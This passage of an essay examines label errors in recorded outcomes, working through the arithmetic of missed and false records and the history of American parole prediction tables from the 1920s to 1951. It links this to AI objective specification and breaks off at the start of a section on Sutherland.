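# Political disagreement over label errors, from parole prediction to AI objectives

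## How a recorded outcome can be wrong in two directions

A risk assessment tool estimates a person's chance of a recorded failure, such as an arrest after release from prison. American courts and parole boards use these tools when deciding on bail, sentences and parole, which is the supervised release of a prisoner before the end of a sentence. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) traces them to proposals of the 1920s, when the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess drew up an early parole table. The tools have always been built from records. Nobody can count the released prisoners who committed a new crime, so the people who build the tools count those whom the police arrested again.

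Suppose a state builds a parole table from rearrests. Its statisticians group past prisoners by age, offense and work history, calculate the share of each group that the police arrested again, and assign that share to every new applicant who fits the group. One critic points out that many released prisoners commit crimes without being arrested, so the table makes applicants look safer than they are. Another replies that the police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing, so the table makes some applicants look more dangerous than they are. Both critics can be right, because the same arrest data can contain both kinds of error.

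One simple claim is that the two complaints divide along political lines, with critics on the right worried about missed crimes and critics on the left worried about innocent people in the arrest files. If this is true, people with opposed politics will correct any shared set of records in opposite directions.

Many readers have learned the history behind the claim from Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a book about getting machine-learning systems to do what people want. Grabb (2024), reviewing the book for a journal of psychiatry and law, describes how it moves from a 1927 effort in Illinois to predict parole violations, through the 1960s and 1970s, to the recent backlash against algorithms in court. Grabb's summary contains no contrast between left and right, so support for that contrast has to come from what the critics themselves wrote rather than from Christian.

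Christian argues that parole tables and advanced AI pose a common problem. In the interview *#92 – Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Christian said that work on a six-parameter formula for parole recommendations and work on a language model with 100 billion parameters were "kind of the same project". About half of the people who heard the idea from Christian at the time disagreed. The link is objective specification, the choice of what developers train or tell an AI system to pursue, including the labels and ratings that define success. A clerk who records an arrest as a failure and a rater who marks a chatbot's answer as good both supply labels that a system will learn to match.

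### Targets, proxy labels and forecasts

The target is what people want a system to predict or pursue. For the parole table, it is new crime after release. The proxy label is the recorded event used in place of the target, such as an arrest or a warrant for violating parole. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, call it "label bias" when analysts observe the outcome of interest only with measurement error, and they consider it present in virtually every real use of algorithms. It also occurs in medicine, where a hospital that wants to find its neediest patients often has only a record of what each patient's care cost.

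A label error occurs when the proxy label does not match the target. In a missed case, the target event happened but nobody recorded it. A false label records a target event that did not happen. When an officer returns a parolee to prison for breaking curfew, the record is accurate if the target is violation of release conditions, but it is a false label if the target is new crime. Some disputes that seem to be about the accuracy of records are therefore about what the target should be.

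A prediction error, by contrast, occurs when the system's forecast disagrees with the proxy label. A forecast in this sense needs a threshold, the score above which a decision-maker acts, for example by refusing release.

The term "false positive" can refer to an error in a label or an error in a forecast, which causes much confusion. In a label, it means an arrest of someone who committed no crime, while in a forecast it means a high score for someone with no later arrest on record. A man who scores high, commits a burglary and escapes arrest counts as a false positive of the forecast, even though the forecast was right about his conduct and the record is wrong. If the police wrongly arrest an innocent woman who scored high, her case counts as a success for the tool.

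The distortion can be large. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) treat reoffense as the true outcome and rearrest as a noisy version of it. They call people who reoffend without being rearrested "hidden recidivists". They applied their method to the commercial tool COMPAS, among others, but invented numbers can illustrate it. Of 1,000 people released, 400 reoffend, and the police arrest 200 of those 400 and nobody else. A tool gives high scores to 120 of the 200 people with an arrest and to 240 of the 800 without one. Measured against arrests, its false positive rate is 240 out of 800, or 30 percent.

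But the 200 hidden recidivists are among those 800. If the tool gave all of them a high score, only 40 of the 600 people who did not reoffend received one, and the rate is below 7 percent. If it gave none of them a high score, the rate is 240 out of 600, or 40 percent. The arrest files are identical in both cases. Fogliato and colleagues show that such extremes are the exact limits on the true rate, and that the observed data alone generally cannot rule them out, however unlikely they seem.

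Fogliato and colleagues also assume in their main analysis that errors run in only one direction, which rules out "false arrests". They call their simplifying assumptions implausible in practice and note that police may arrest people for crimes they did not commit. But because of this assumption, their calculation cannot address the second critic's complaint. Anyone who reads a technical study of label error as evidence in this dispute should first check which of the two errors its model allows.

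### The arithmetic of a recorded rate

Three quantities determine how often an event appears in the files. Let *p* be the true rate, the share of people for whom the target event happens. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of true events that somebody records. Let *f* be the false-label rate, the share of people without a true event who get a record anyway. The recorded rate *r* is then

*r* = *d*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*)

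The first term contains the true events that reach the file and the second contains the false labels. Epidemiologists use the same equation for imperfect medical tests, where *d* is the test's sensitivity and 1 − *f* its specificity. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *r* = *f* + (*d* − *f*)·*p*, and so

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives this correction in medical notation. The correction fails when *d* equals *f*, because the denominator is then zero. In that case, the innocent and the guilty are equally likely to have a record, so the records carry no information about how many people are guilty.

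Suppose 400 of 1,000 released people reoffend, the detection rate is 0.5, and the false-label rate is 0.05. The police then record 200 of the 400 reoffenders and 30 of the 600 others, so the recorded rate is 23 percent when the true rate is 40 percent. The correction subtracts the false-label rate from the recorded rate (0.23 − 0.05 = 0.18) and divides the result by the detection rate minus the false-label rate (0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45), which gives the true rate of 0.4.

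Each critic can find support in these figures. The first can point out that missed cases outnumber false labels by 200 to 30, and that about a quarter of the 770 people with clean files committed a crime. The second can point to the 230 people with records. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for the share of positive results that are true, which here is 200 out of 230, or 87 percent. The other 13 percent committed no crime but will still have the record at their next parole hearing.

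The balance between the two errors depends on how common the offense is. If only 50 of the 1,000 people reoffend and both error rates stay the same, the police miss 25 offenders and wrongly record about 48 people, so roughly two records in three are false. Real detection rates differ from crime to crime, which complicates the comparison. Still, the frequency of the offense matters for the political claim, because critics may fear different errors depending on whether they have rare or common offenses in mind, whatever their party.

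These calculations require *d* and *f*, but in practice the files supply only *r*, so critics have to assume the other two. Suppose the recorded rate is 23 percent. A critic who believes that the police catch 30 percent of offenders and never arrest an innocent person will calculate that about 767 of the 1,000 reoffended. A critic who believes that the police catch 90 percent of offenders and also record 10 percent of the innocent as reoffending will calculate about 163. Both calculations follow from their assumptions, and both fit the files.

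Only evidence from outside the files can narrow that range. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* states that, in medicine, the correction requires unbiased estimates of the test's accuracy. A laboratory can often get them by checking a sample of patients with a better test, but criminal justice has no such test available. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe estimating true offending directly as difficult and perhaps impossible, in part because crimes that nobody reports to the police never enter administrative records.

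### Two groups with the same conduct

A second group also has 1,000 people, of whom 400 reoffend, and the same false-label rate of 0.05, but its detection rate is only 0.25. The police record 100 offenders and 30 innocent people, 130 in all. This is unequal detection, a difference between groups in the detection rate for the same conduct. A tool that learns from these files will score members of the first group almost 1.8 times as high as members of the second, although the two groups reoffend at the same rate.

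One reader concludes that the first group is over-recorded, since the police catch its members twice as often for the same behavior. Another concludes that the second group is under-recorded, since 300 of its offenders escape. They agree on every number but disagree about which detection rate is the proper one, and the formula doesn't determine that. Lowering detection in the first group to 0.25 would give both groups 130 records and leave 100 more cases undetected. Raising it in the second group to 0.5 would give both groups 230 records and lead to 100 more arrests.

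The first group's additional 100 records all concern real offenses, so none contains a false label. Saying that a group is over-recorded is therefore a different complaint from saying that the records include innocent people, though a critic may well make both. Anyone who sorts critics by the error they fear has to distinguish the two complaints.

The example also granted the readers more knowledge than they would have. Given only the totals, 230 and 130, at least three accounts fit.

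| Account | Group | People who reoffend | Correctly recorded | Missed cases | False labels | Total recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal detection | First | 400 | 200 | 200 | 30 | 230 |
| | Second | 400 | 100 | 300 | 30 | 130 |
| Unequal false labels | First | 400 | 100 | 300 | 130 | 230 |
| | Second | 400 | 100 | 300 | 30 | 130 |
| Different conduct | First | 400 | 200 | 200 | 30 | 230 |
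| | Second | 178 | 89 | 89 | 41 | 130 |

In the second account, the police wrongly record more than a fifth of the first group's innocent members. In the third, they treat both groups alike, and the gap comes from behavior. An analyst who sees only the last column cannot tell which account is correct, so the choice between them will depend mostly on the analyst's prior opinion of the police.

### When the ranking of risks survives

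Some label errors do no harm if a parole board wants to know only which applicants are riskier than others, not their true rates of offending. Suppose there are no false labels and the police detect half of all offenses in every class of prisoner. Classes with true rates of 60, 40 and 20 percent then have recorded rates of 30, 20 and 10 percent. Every figure is too low, but the order is right because each rate is multiplied by the same positive number. A uniform false-label rate, *f*, also preserves the order as long as the detection rate, *d*, is greater than *f*. With *f* at 0.05, the recorded rates are 32, 23 and 14 percent.

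Theorists have extended the result well beyond this case. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that under a broad class of label errors, including some whose likelihood varies from person to person, the probabilities in the corrupted data keep the same order as those in the clean data. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) covers data in which some true cases are labeled and everything else is unlabeled, much like arrest files with missed cases but no false arrests. If an analyst's estimate of the labeling probability is wrong by the same factor for everyone, the best possible ranking stays the same. An analyst who thinks the police catch half of all offenders, when they catch a quarter, will misjudge everyone's level of risk but still rank people correctly. According to the same paper, estimation errors can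 have a much larger effect when the estimated labeling probability is close to zero, which is a concern for poorly policed crimes.

Whether ranking the classes correctly is enough depends on how the board sets its threshold. A board that releases the safest third of applicants will make the same choices with the recorded rates as with the true ones. A board that refuses anyone with a risk above 35 percent would refuse the first two classes if it knew the true rates, but it refuses nobody when it uses the recorded rates of 30, 20 and 10 percent. Missed crimes are therefore a strong objection to the second board's method but a weak one to the first's.

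Unequal detection can reverse the order of the two classes. If the police detect a quarter of the offenses in the class with a true rate of 60 percent and half of those in the class with a true rate of 40 percent, the recorded rates are 15 and 20 percent, and the more dangerous class looks safer. When offenses in the safer class are detected more often and there are no false labels, the order reverses if the detection rates differ by a larger factor than the true rates. Here the detection rates differ by a factor of 2 and the true rates by a factor of 1.5. If the second class had a true rate of 20 percent, the true rates would differ by a factor of 3 and the order would hold.

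Unequal detection also distorts the personal histories a tool uses to make forecasts. One arrest corresponds on average to two offenses where the police detect half of all offenses, and to four where they detect a quarter. If two people have one past arrest each, the one from the more heavily policed neighborhood has probably committed fewer crimes, yet is more likely to be arrested again. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated this situation to compare a model that used only past arrests with one that also used the neighborhood. The fuller model always predicted future arrests better, so it would always have looked better on the usual check of a tool, its accuracy against the proxy label. But it predicted future crime worse when the neighborhood had little to do with behavior, and better only when the connection was strong enough. Choosing between the models therefore requires an assumption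 about behavior that cannot be confirmed with arrest data.

### "Left" and "right" across a century

The political terms in the claim also need care, because their meaning in American politics has changed considerably. "Left" and "right" go back to the seating of the French parliament after the Revolution, and their most durable meaning concerns equality. The left wants to reduce social and economic hierarchy, and the right accepts or defends more of it. When the first parole tables appeared, the New Deal had not yet provoked the fiscal conservatism of later decades, the civil rights movement had not yet reshaped social conservatism, and modern liberalism was still taking form. Stevenson and Cox trace risk assessment to eugenic criminology, which attributed most crime to an inferior class of people tainted from birth. Eugenics had both progressive and conservative supporters in the 1920s,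 so even the idea that risk assessment grew out of was not clearly left or right.

Neither the left nor the right holds a single view of the state. On the right, a conservative who puts public order first has reason to fear undetected crime, while a libertarian has reason to fear wrongful arrest. On the left, there is distrust of the police but also demand that they pursue crimes they have long neglected.

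The best evidence of a critic's politics is what they declared at the time, or the party or organization they worked for. A complaint about undetected crime cannot itself count as evidence of conservatism, because the claim that conservatives make this complaint would then be true by definition.

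## The first parole tables and the fear of undetected crime, 1923–1951

### Why parole boards wanted forecasts

Parole boards needed forecasts because the law left them to decide how long many prisoners would serve. Under an indeterminate sentence, the law sets a minimum and a maximum, and a board, rather than the judge, later picks a release date between them. The range could be as wide as one year to life, which was the penalty for burglary in Illinois in the 1930s, according to Van Vechten (1937), in *The Parole Violation Rate*.

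Stevenson and Cox trace such sentences to the Australian convict colonies of the early nineteenth century, where administrators found that convicts worked harder when good conduct could shorten their terms. American reformatories, which offered schooling and job training, added the aim of changing a prisoner's character. Zebulon Brockway, who founded the system in the United States, boasted of reforming 80 percent of inmates and blamed inborn defects for the rest. By the 1920s the emphasis had moved from reform to locking up prisoners thought to be beyond it. The same sentence could free one burglar after a year and hold another for decades, depending on what the board expected each to do.

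Board members had little to base that expectation on. Many relied on a brief talk with the prisoner, a summary of the offense and whatever skill in judging character they had picked up in business, law or politics.

In 1923 Sam Warner, a professor at the University of Oregon, asked whether prison records could help a parole board decide whom to release. He compared men who had succeeded on parole from the Massachusetts Reformatory with men who had failed. The board had about 60 pieces of information about each man, and Warner concluded that none of them would improve its decisions. According to Stevenson and Cox, he thought a glance at the figures was enough to show this.

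Hornell Hart, a little-known child welfare researcher in Iowa, replied within the year. He applied formal statistical tests to Warner's data and found several differences between the two groups too large to put down to chance. He proposed combining the useful items into a "prognostic score". A board considering a man with 21 points would learn that 80 percent of past prisoners with similar scores had violated parole. Hart claimed that the reformatory could halve its violations with data it was already collecting.

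Hart's claim was about recorded violations, which a board could reduce by releasing men who were less likely to commit crimes or men who were less likely to get caught. Neither Hart's successors nor their critics spent much time on this difference. Stevenson and Cox find that researchers over the next two decades debated how many items to include and how to weight them, but took for granted what the scores measured.

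### Burgess's 21 factors

In 1926, prisoners in Illinois killed a deputy warden during an escape. Police who searched his office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling paroles for cash and political favors. Calls to abolish parole grew. The governor appointed a commission of independent experts, and Burgess drew up his table for its 1928 report.

*Parole Prediction* (Schuessler 1955) explains Burgess's method. Burgess took the records of 3,000 men, 1,000 from each of three Illinois prisons, and noted whether each man had violated parole. He then sorted the men into classes on each of 21 factors, such as type of offense, number of associates and nationality, and calculated the share of each class who had violated. A man received one point for every class he belonged to whose violation rate was below the overall rate. To take invented figures, if 28 percent of all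 the men had violated parole but only 20 percent of those with regular work had, every regular worker got a point. Each man's points added up to a score from 0 to 21. Burgess then grouped men with similar scores and calculated how many in each group had violated parole.

The best-known result covers the 1,000 men from the prison at Joliet.

| Points | Men in group | Minor violators (%) | Major violators (%) | All violators (%) |
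|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 14–15 | 140 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 13 | 91 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| 12 | 106 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 15.1 |
| 11 | 110 | 13.6 | 9.1 | 22.7 |
| 10 | 88 | 19.3 | 14.8 | 34.1 |
| 7–9 | 287 | 15.0 | 28.9 | 43.9 |
| 5–6 | 85 | 23.4 | 43.7 | 67.1 |
| 2–4 | 25 | 12.0 | 64.0 | 76.0 |

The violation rate rises with each group, from 1.5 percent in the best to 76 percent in the worst. Across all nine groups, about 285 of the 1,000 men violated parole. But the worst group contains only 25 men, so a few different outcomes would have changed its rate considerably. A board also could not tell from the table which low-scoring applicants would be among the 24 percent who completed parole.

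The Harvard criminologists Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck objected early to the equal weights, because a factor strongly connected to failure counted no more than a weakly connected one. In *Prediction Methods and Parole* (1931), the sociologist George Vold tested the point on 1,192 men in Minnesota, where the overall violation rate was 21.8 percent. Weighted and unweighted scores ranked the men in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. Vold also split the men randomly into two halves and found that the violation rate for the same score differed somewhat between them by chance alone.

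Illinois began using the method in 1933. Laune's *A Technique for Developing Criteria of Parolability* describes how the state hired sociologists to apply it to every man in the state penitentiary who came before the parole board. By 1936 the prisons were using three tables, and in two of them the groups' violation rates ranged from 1 to 99 percent. The board received each applicant's group and its violation rate, along with a psychiatrist's report, a criminal history and a report on the job and home that awaited him. Burgess warned the board not to use the rate mechanically.

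### Nationality and eugenics among the factors

Some of Burgess's factors now look like judgments about what sort of person a prisoner was, rather than facts about him. Besides nationality, they included "mental age", psychiatric personality type and a "social type" such as hobo, gangster or ne'er-do-well. Burgess also scored the neighborhood a man came from, and his private notes had separate categories for Black neighborhoods. Almost everything in the score was known by the time of sentencing. The only item about conduct in prison was the punishment record, so a prisoner who had changed in other ways could do little to improve his score.

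Stevenson and Cox see the influence of eugenics here. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and Hart had written that the children of "the weak-minded, the diseased and the criminal" would poison the race. The evidence against Burgess is more circumstantial, because he wrote little about biological causes of crime and became famous for explaining it by the conditions of city neighborhoods. Stevenson and Cox argue that he regarded heredity as a real cause that lay outside a sociologist's field. Burgess's assistant Clark Tibbitts, who built a similar table for the reformatory at Pontiac, gave prisoners "black marks" for unfavorable traits, including being Black.

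Nationality and neighborhood also raise the question of whether the labels were accurate. Under Burgess's method, a nationality earned a point if its members had a low recorded violation rate. If parole officers or the police watched Italians more closely than Swedes, Italians would lose the point even if the two groups behaved identically. No measurement from the 1920s shows whether this happened, but similar doubts were raised at the time. As Stevenson and Cox note, Black social scientists of the period argued that crime statistics were too unreliable to support any conclusion about the criminal tendencies of Black people or immigrants. Tibbitts took the opposite side in a long report on immigrants and crime, written during that debate. Criticism of who ended up in the records was therefore in print when Illinois adopted its tables, though it concerned crime statistics in general.

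The Gluecks were not lenient, but they left race and nationality out of their own table. Both came from families of Jewish immigrants from Eastern Europe, and Stevenson and Cox suggest that this may have made them more sensitive to ethnic prejudice.

### The Gluecks look outside the files

In 1930 the Gluecks published *500 Criminal Careers*, a study of about 500 men who had left the Massachusetts Reformatory in 1921 and 1922. Other researchers also followed prisoners beyond the end of parole. Sampson's *After Careers of 424 Paroled Wisconsin Criminals* tracked men for an average of more than five years after discharge, and Vold searched Minnesota's official files for later criminal records. The Gluecks went further by trying to find out about crimes that no official had recorded.

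They hired a small team of part-time investigators to find men who had moved, gone to sea or changed their names. The investigators had to ask about each man without letting neighbors or employers learn that he had been in prison. The Harvard Crimson, which interviewed Sheldon Glueck when the book appeared, reported that the researchers had kept in touch with 90 percent of the men. A 1952 magazine article gave the figure as 95 percent and said some men had been traced to China and Australia. Stevenson and Cox, who quote the article, remark that such a success rate almost strains belief.

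Once the investigators had found a man, they tried to win his confidence. Lloyd Ohlin, a sociologist who worked for the Illinois prison system and later reviewed the method, noted that some former parolees admitted to offenses missing from official records. In other cases the authorities had known about a minor offense and ignored it to give the man another chance. The Gluecks counted both kinds of offense, which this report calls missed cases, but Ohlin thought it unlikely that even they had found them all.

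Glueck told The Harvard Crimson that 80 percent of the men had continued committing crimes, whereas people had generally accepted that about 80 percent of released prisoners reformed. The men the Gluecks could not trace cannot explain the difference. If the Gluecks reached 450 of 500 men and 360 of those had failed, the failure rate for the whole group would be 72 percent even if every missing man had reformed.

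The reversal, however, reflects more than the crime that the authorities had missed. The old 80 percent was a matter of reputation and had not been measured, and it resembles Brockway's boast about his own reformatory. The Gluecks also followed the men for longer than a parole officer would, which gave the men more time to fail. Above all, they defined failure more broadly. Stevenson and Cox point out that it included conduct the Gluecks considered delinquent even when it had not led the authorities to revoke parole, and in some cases even when it was not a crime. The Gluecks' 80 percent therefore combines better detection, a longer follow-up and a stricter standard, and the figure alone does not show how much each contributed.

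The Gluecks adopted a stricter standard to reduce the number of undetected offenders counted as successes, but it introduced the opposite error. Investigators marked some men as failures for disreputable but lawful behavior, and those labels were false if the target was new crime.

Because of this result, the Gluecks wanted panels of psychiatrists and other experts to take over sentencing from judges and to keep dangerous people in custody or under supervision for as long as necessary, since "a deplorable proportion of criminals never reform". In a 1937 article, Sheldon Glueck called for "a wholly indeterminate sentence" that could last for life. The couple's own prediction table, built from six facts about a man's crimes, work habits and mental condition, would help the panels decide whom to release.

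High failure rates could also be a reason to send fewer people to reformatories, rather than to lengthen terms, if the institutions were to blame. Time's *Pre-Gangster Prophylaxis* blamed them when it reported a study of Massachusetts ex-convicts in which three out of four returned to jail. The magazine said most of the men had arrived for petty offenses and had learned crime inside.

The Gluecks are the best candidates in this period for critics who feared missed crimes, but they are hard to call conservatives. Much like the Progressive reformers of the previous generation, who came from several political camps, they trusted experts and wanted the state to do more to prevent crime, although lifelong confinement may sound like a right-wing policy today. Any party label for them would be an inference from their proposals.

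### The newspapers, Hoover and Burgess's reply

Most of the public attack on parole was simpler. Burgess described it in an address to the American Prison Association, published as *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (1936). He said the average citizen wondered why the police, prosecutors and courts went to the trouble of convicting a criminal if the parole board was going to turn him loose. The previous year, Chicago newspapers had run editorials with titles such as "Sloppy Parole" and "Abolish the Parole Board?". In another, "The Busy Parolee", the newspaper listed five crimes that paroled convicts had committed within three days and asked why citizens were paying for the system.

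J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation, took the same complaint to a national audience in speeches during the 1930s, accusing parole authorities of sentimentality and of releasing dangerous men. The bank robber John Dillinger was a famous example for opponents of parole. Indiana had paroled him in 1933, about a year before federal agents shot him. Hoover was serving a Democratic president, Franklin Roosevelt, when he gave these speeches, although his fierce anti-communism makes it easy to put him on the right.

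Yet neither the editorials nor a case like Dillinger's concerned undetected crime. The editorial writers knew about the five crimes because the police had connected them with parolees. They complained that boards released the wrong men, which is a criticism of decisions and forecasts. Some of these critics may also have believed that many more crimes went unrecorded, but they did not argue this in the editorials Burgess quoted. Burgess did not name the newspapers, so their politics cannot be matched to what they wrote.

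Burgess took the public's concern seriously. He told the prison officials that protecting society came "first, and foremost", and that reforming prisoners was the best way to do it. He reported that at one institution, the violation rate among more than 1,000 men released under the current board was 24.4 percent lower than officials had expected from the table. At a second institution, it was 40 percent lower.

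Burgess saw that the second figure overstated the improvement, because the board had been choosing more men from the groups with low violation rates. Failures would have dropped even if nobody's behavior had changed. He therefore recalculated the expected rate for the mix of risks the board had actually released. The shortfall shrank to 18.8 percent, though it was 34.2 percent among the poor and bad risks. He credited the board's choices, better supervision and the greater efficiency of the whole justice system, and concluded that parole seemed to have protected the people of Illinois better in the last three years than at any time in the previous twelve.

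This reply to the newspapers had some force, because they had generalized from a few dramatic cases and Burgess gave a rate for everyone. One weakness is that Illinois had been using the tables for only three years, while men there spent more than three years on parole on average. Many of the men in his comparison must therefore still have had time left to fail, and Burgess did not mention adjusting for this. If the expected rates came from men who had finished their parole, part of the improvement would have disappeared as the years passed.

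### A low violation rate as a warning sign

A critic who suspected undetected crime had a more basic reason to be unimpressed. The recorded violation rate falls when detection gets worse as well as when conduct improves. Suppose that 40 percent of parolees violate, that officers detect three-quarters of them, and that no one is wrongly recorded as a violator. The recorded rate is then 30 percent. A drop of 24.4 percent, the size Burgess reported, would bring it down to about 22.7 percent. This could happen because only 30 percent of parolees now violate, or equally because 40 percent still violate and officers now detect 57 percent of them rather than 75 percent. The public would be safer in the first case but less safe in the second, because more offenders would remain at large.

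Burgess's one piece of evidence from outside the parole files was that the number of major crimes known to the Chicago police in 1935 was the lowest for years. Victims report many such crimes, so the count does not depend on the diligence of parole officers. The low count makes a large hidden increase in offending by parolees less plausible, but it does not show what share of the city's crime parolees committed.

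The way Illinois used the forecasts may also have affected the records. The state gave parole officers each man's predicted chance of failure, and Burgess described their job as preventing the predicted failure. An officer could do this by finding a man work or by deciding not to report him. Ohlin later observed that officers often overlooked minor infractions if they thought a parolee might settle down. A fall in recorded violations could therefore reflect kindness, good supervision or neglect. But officers who watched men with bad forecasts more closely would have caught more of their violations, making the table look more accurate than it was.

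In these exchanges, only Courtlandt Van Vechten, a supporter of parole, made the detection argument explicitly. He had worked as an actuary in the Illinois prisons before moving to Wayne University in Detroit, and his article appeared in the next issue of the journal that had printed Burgess's address. Van Vechten argued that several improvements to a parole system would raise its violation rate, although almost everyone assumes that a lower rate means a better system. A state that paroles more of its prisoners will include worse risks. More detailed rules give parolees more ways to commit a violation, and longer supervision gives them more time to do so. Finally, he wrote, "the better the enforcement, the greater the number of detected violations".

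An extremely low rate was therefore suspicious, because it meant that a state was either misrepresenting its results or using parole too little to protect the public. Van Vechten guessed that a rate of 50 to 60 percent was about normal in a well-run system like that of Illinois, roughly twice the rate in the original Joliet table. Minnesota's rate was lower, at 21.8 percent, but Vold reported that Minnesota paroled only about a third of its prisoners, while Illinois released almost all of them on parole. By Van Vechten's reasoning, comparing the two rates reveals little about which state's parolees behaved better.

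Van Vechten was writing mainly about breaches of parole rules, such as staying out after nine in the evening or leaving the county without permission. He did not claim that Illinois was missing large numbers of serious crimes, but his reasoning applies to those too, and it undercuts how Burgess had used the figures a few weeks earlier. Both men defended parole and wanted to protect the public. Burgess took a fall in violations as good news, but Van Vechten had given reasons to ask how hard anyone was looking for them.

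So there was one explicit argument about undetected crime, Van Vechten's, and he did not oppose parole. The Gluecks' research method could count as a second, since they spent years looking for unrecorded offenses and must have suspected that these existed. Van Vechten did not state his party or wider politics in his article, but he did complain that the public underestimated how severe the system was. He noted that studies had found prisoners served more time under indeterminate sentences than under the fixed sentences they replaced, and that Illinois judges and prosecutors sent the board four requests for leniency for every protest against it. These remarks suggest that he was not a conservative who worried about missed crimes because he wanted harsher treatment.

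### Ohlin's three measures of failure

By 1951 Illinois had almost twenty years of experience with parole prediction, and Ohlin wrote a manual so that other states could copy its methods. Unlike most of his predecessors, he asked what a parole table should predict, and he considered three answers.

The first was a parolee's total adjustment, meaning how well he was doing at work, in his family and in his free time. Ohlin called this the ideal but thought the information would be hard to collect routinely, because in most states parole officers' reports varied in accuracy and detail, and there was little agreement about what counted as adjustment. He suggested that some of the larger states with well-organized supervision could perhaps expand their officers' reports to supply it.

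The second was continued criminality, whether or not the authorities knew of it. This was the Gluecks' approach, and Ohlin thought an accurate measure of it would be very useful. He rejected it for everyday work because of the cost, since a state would need highly trained staff to persuade former prisoners to admit to crimes. Official records were a poor substitute because states often did not know about offenses their parolees had committed elsewhere. Hoover's bureau was helping by collecting fingerprint reports from around the country, but many local police forces sent incomplete returns.

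That left the parole violation warrant, the order that sends a parolee back to prison. A clerk could find it in the files without judging anyone's character. Illinois had measured parole failure by these warrants since 1933, and Ohlin continued to do so.

Ohlin acknowledged that a warrant was not proof of crime. Some crimes went undetected, and many men returned to prison for technical violations, which are breaches of parole rules, had not committed any crime. But when officers suspected a man of a new offense and could not prove it, they frequently sent him back for breaking a rule, so some men returned for technical violations had in fact committed crimes. Ohlin judged that the net result was probably "a fair approximation" of the extent of criminal activity among parolees, at least where supervision was good.

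Ohlin's discussion is more balanced than anything the two sides had said in the 1930s, because he acknowledges both label errors. But it relies on a guess about their sizes, and even a correct guess would have been correct only about a total. He had no estimate of the number of undetected crimes or of innocent technical violators, and researchers did not seriously try to measure both errors until decades later.

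If 300 of 1,000 parolees commit new crimes, officers might obtain warrants for 200 of them and miss the other 100. They might also return 100 men to prison on warrants for breaking parole rules, though these men committed no new crime. The files would then record 300 failures, which matches the true number of offenders, but 200 men would be misclassified. A third of the men with warrants would have committed no new crime, and one in seven of the men with clean records would have committed one.

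The errors may not cancel out within groups either. Suppose that half the parolees live in a city with strict supervision and half in a rural district with hardly any, and that 150 men in each place commit crimes. In the city, officers catch 130 offenders and return 80 others for breaking parole rules. In the rural district, they catch 70 offenders and return 20 others for breaking rules. The state still has 300 warrants and 300 offenders, but the recorded failure rate is 42 percent in the city and 18 percent in the rural district, though the true rate is 30 percent in both. An actuary who added place of residence to the table would forecast warrants more accurately but crime less fairly.

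Ohlin warned that warrants would understate crime by more in areas of poor supervision, which gave his readers good reason to expect such differences. He did not add that prisoners from those areas would therefore look like better risks than they were.

Burgess's own table suggests that technical violations, too, were unevenly spread across score groups. In later Illinois practice, a "major" violator had committed a new crime and a "minor" violator had broken parole rules. If Burgess used the words the same way, about 112 of the 285 violators at Joliet were returned to prison without a new crime on record. These minor violators made up well over half of the violators with scores of 10 or 11, but 3 of the 19 in the group with the worst scores.

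This matters more for some uses of the table than for others. When only major violations count as failures, the nine groups stay in the same order, so a board that wanted to release the safest applicants first would choose the same men. But the distances between the groups change. Men with 5 or 6 points were three times as likely as men with 11 points to violate parole in any way, but almost five times as likely to commit a recorded new crime. A board that refused any group with a failure rate above 20 percent would refuse the men with 11 points if it counted all violations (22.7 percent) and accept them if it counted only recorded new crimes (9.1 percent).

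One defense of Ohlin's choice is that a parole board may care about warrants for their own sake. He wrote that a table based on warrants identifies the cases that will give officials trouble, and that a serious crime by a parolee could set off attacks on the whole system, which made employers and sponsors unwilling to take on other parolees. An undetected crime provokes no such attacks, so warrants come close to measuring what matters to a board that wants to avoid them, rather than to protect the public.

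### Forecasts that ran too high

The balance between the errors could also shift over time. In 1938 the Illinois actuaries produced a new table from the records of 9,000 men, scored on 27 items. Michael Hakeem checked it against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940. Schuessler reports that their violation rates were lower than forecast throughout the table, by about 13 percent on average. Ohlin confirmed the result in his 1954 doctoral dissertation, using 8,013 men released from 1936 to 1944. They violated parole significantly less often than the men released from 1925 to 1935, whose records had been used to build the table.

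Judged by the warrants, the table had overstated the prisoners' risk. A board that refused everyone above a fixed level of risk would have kept some men in prison because of outdated figures. Schuessler attributed the change to major social developments that made it easier or harder to succeed on parole. His explanation is reasonable, since the period began in the Depression and ended in a wartime boom, when a former prisoner had a far better chance of finding a job.

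But the warrants could not confirm it. The recorded rate would also have fallen if officers had become more forgiving, or had more men to supervise and less time for each. Hakeem's figures were as consistent with the belief that prisons were full of men who posed no threat as with the belief that parole officers had stopped paying attention, and people on either side could cite them. The validation studies measured prediction errors and contained no information about label errors.

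The same is true of the other tests that researchers applied to the tables in these years. Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan compared 22 published tables with a forecast that gives every prisoner the most common outcome. On average the tables made only 16 percent fewer mistakes, because most prisoners fell into groups with outcome rates close to the average. Schuessler concluded that the field needed better information about prisoners and their circumstances, but he did not list better information about what they had done after release.

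Ohlin responded to the falling rates by revising the table every year. A full parole period lasted five years, too long to wait for new results, but he found a stable relationship between the number of men who violated in the first year and the number who eventually did. He could use each year's early violations to update the forecasts. With this correction, the tables predicted later violation rates reasonably well. But if the rates had fallen because supervision was weaker, the yearly revision would have lowered the forecasts to match, and the revised table would still have predicted the later rates reasonably well.

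## The critique from the left and the joint campaign against parole, 1940–1984

### Sutherland on business crime

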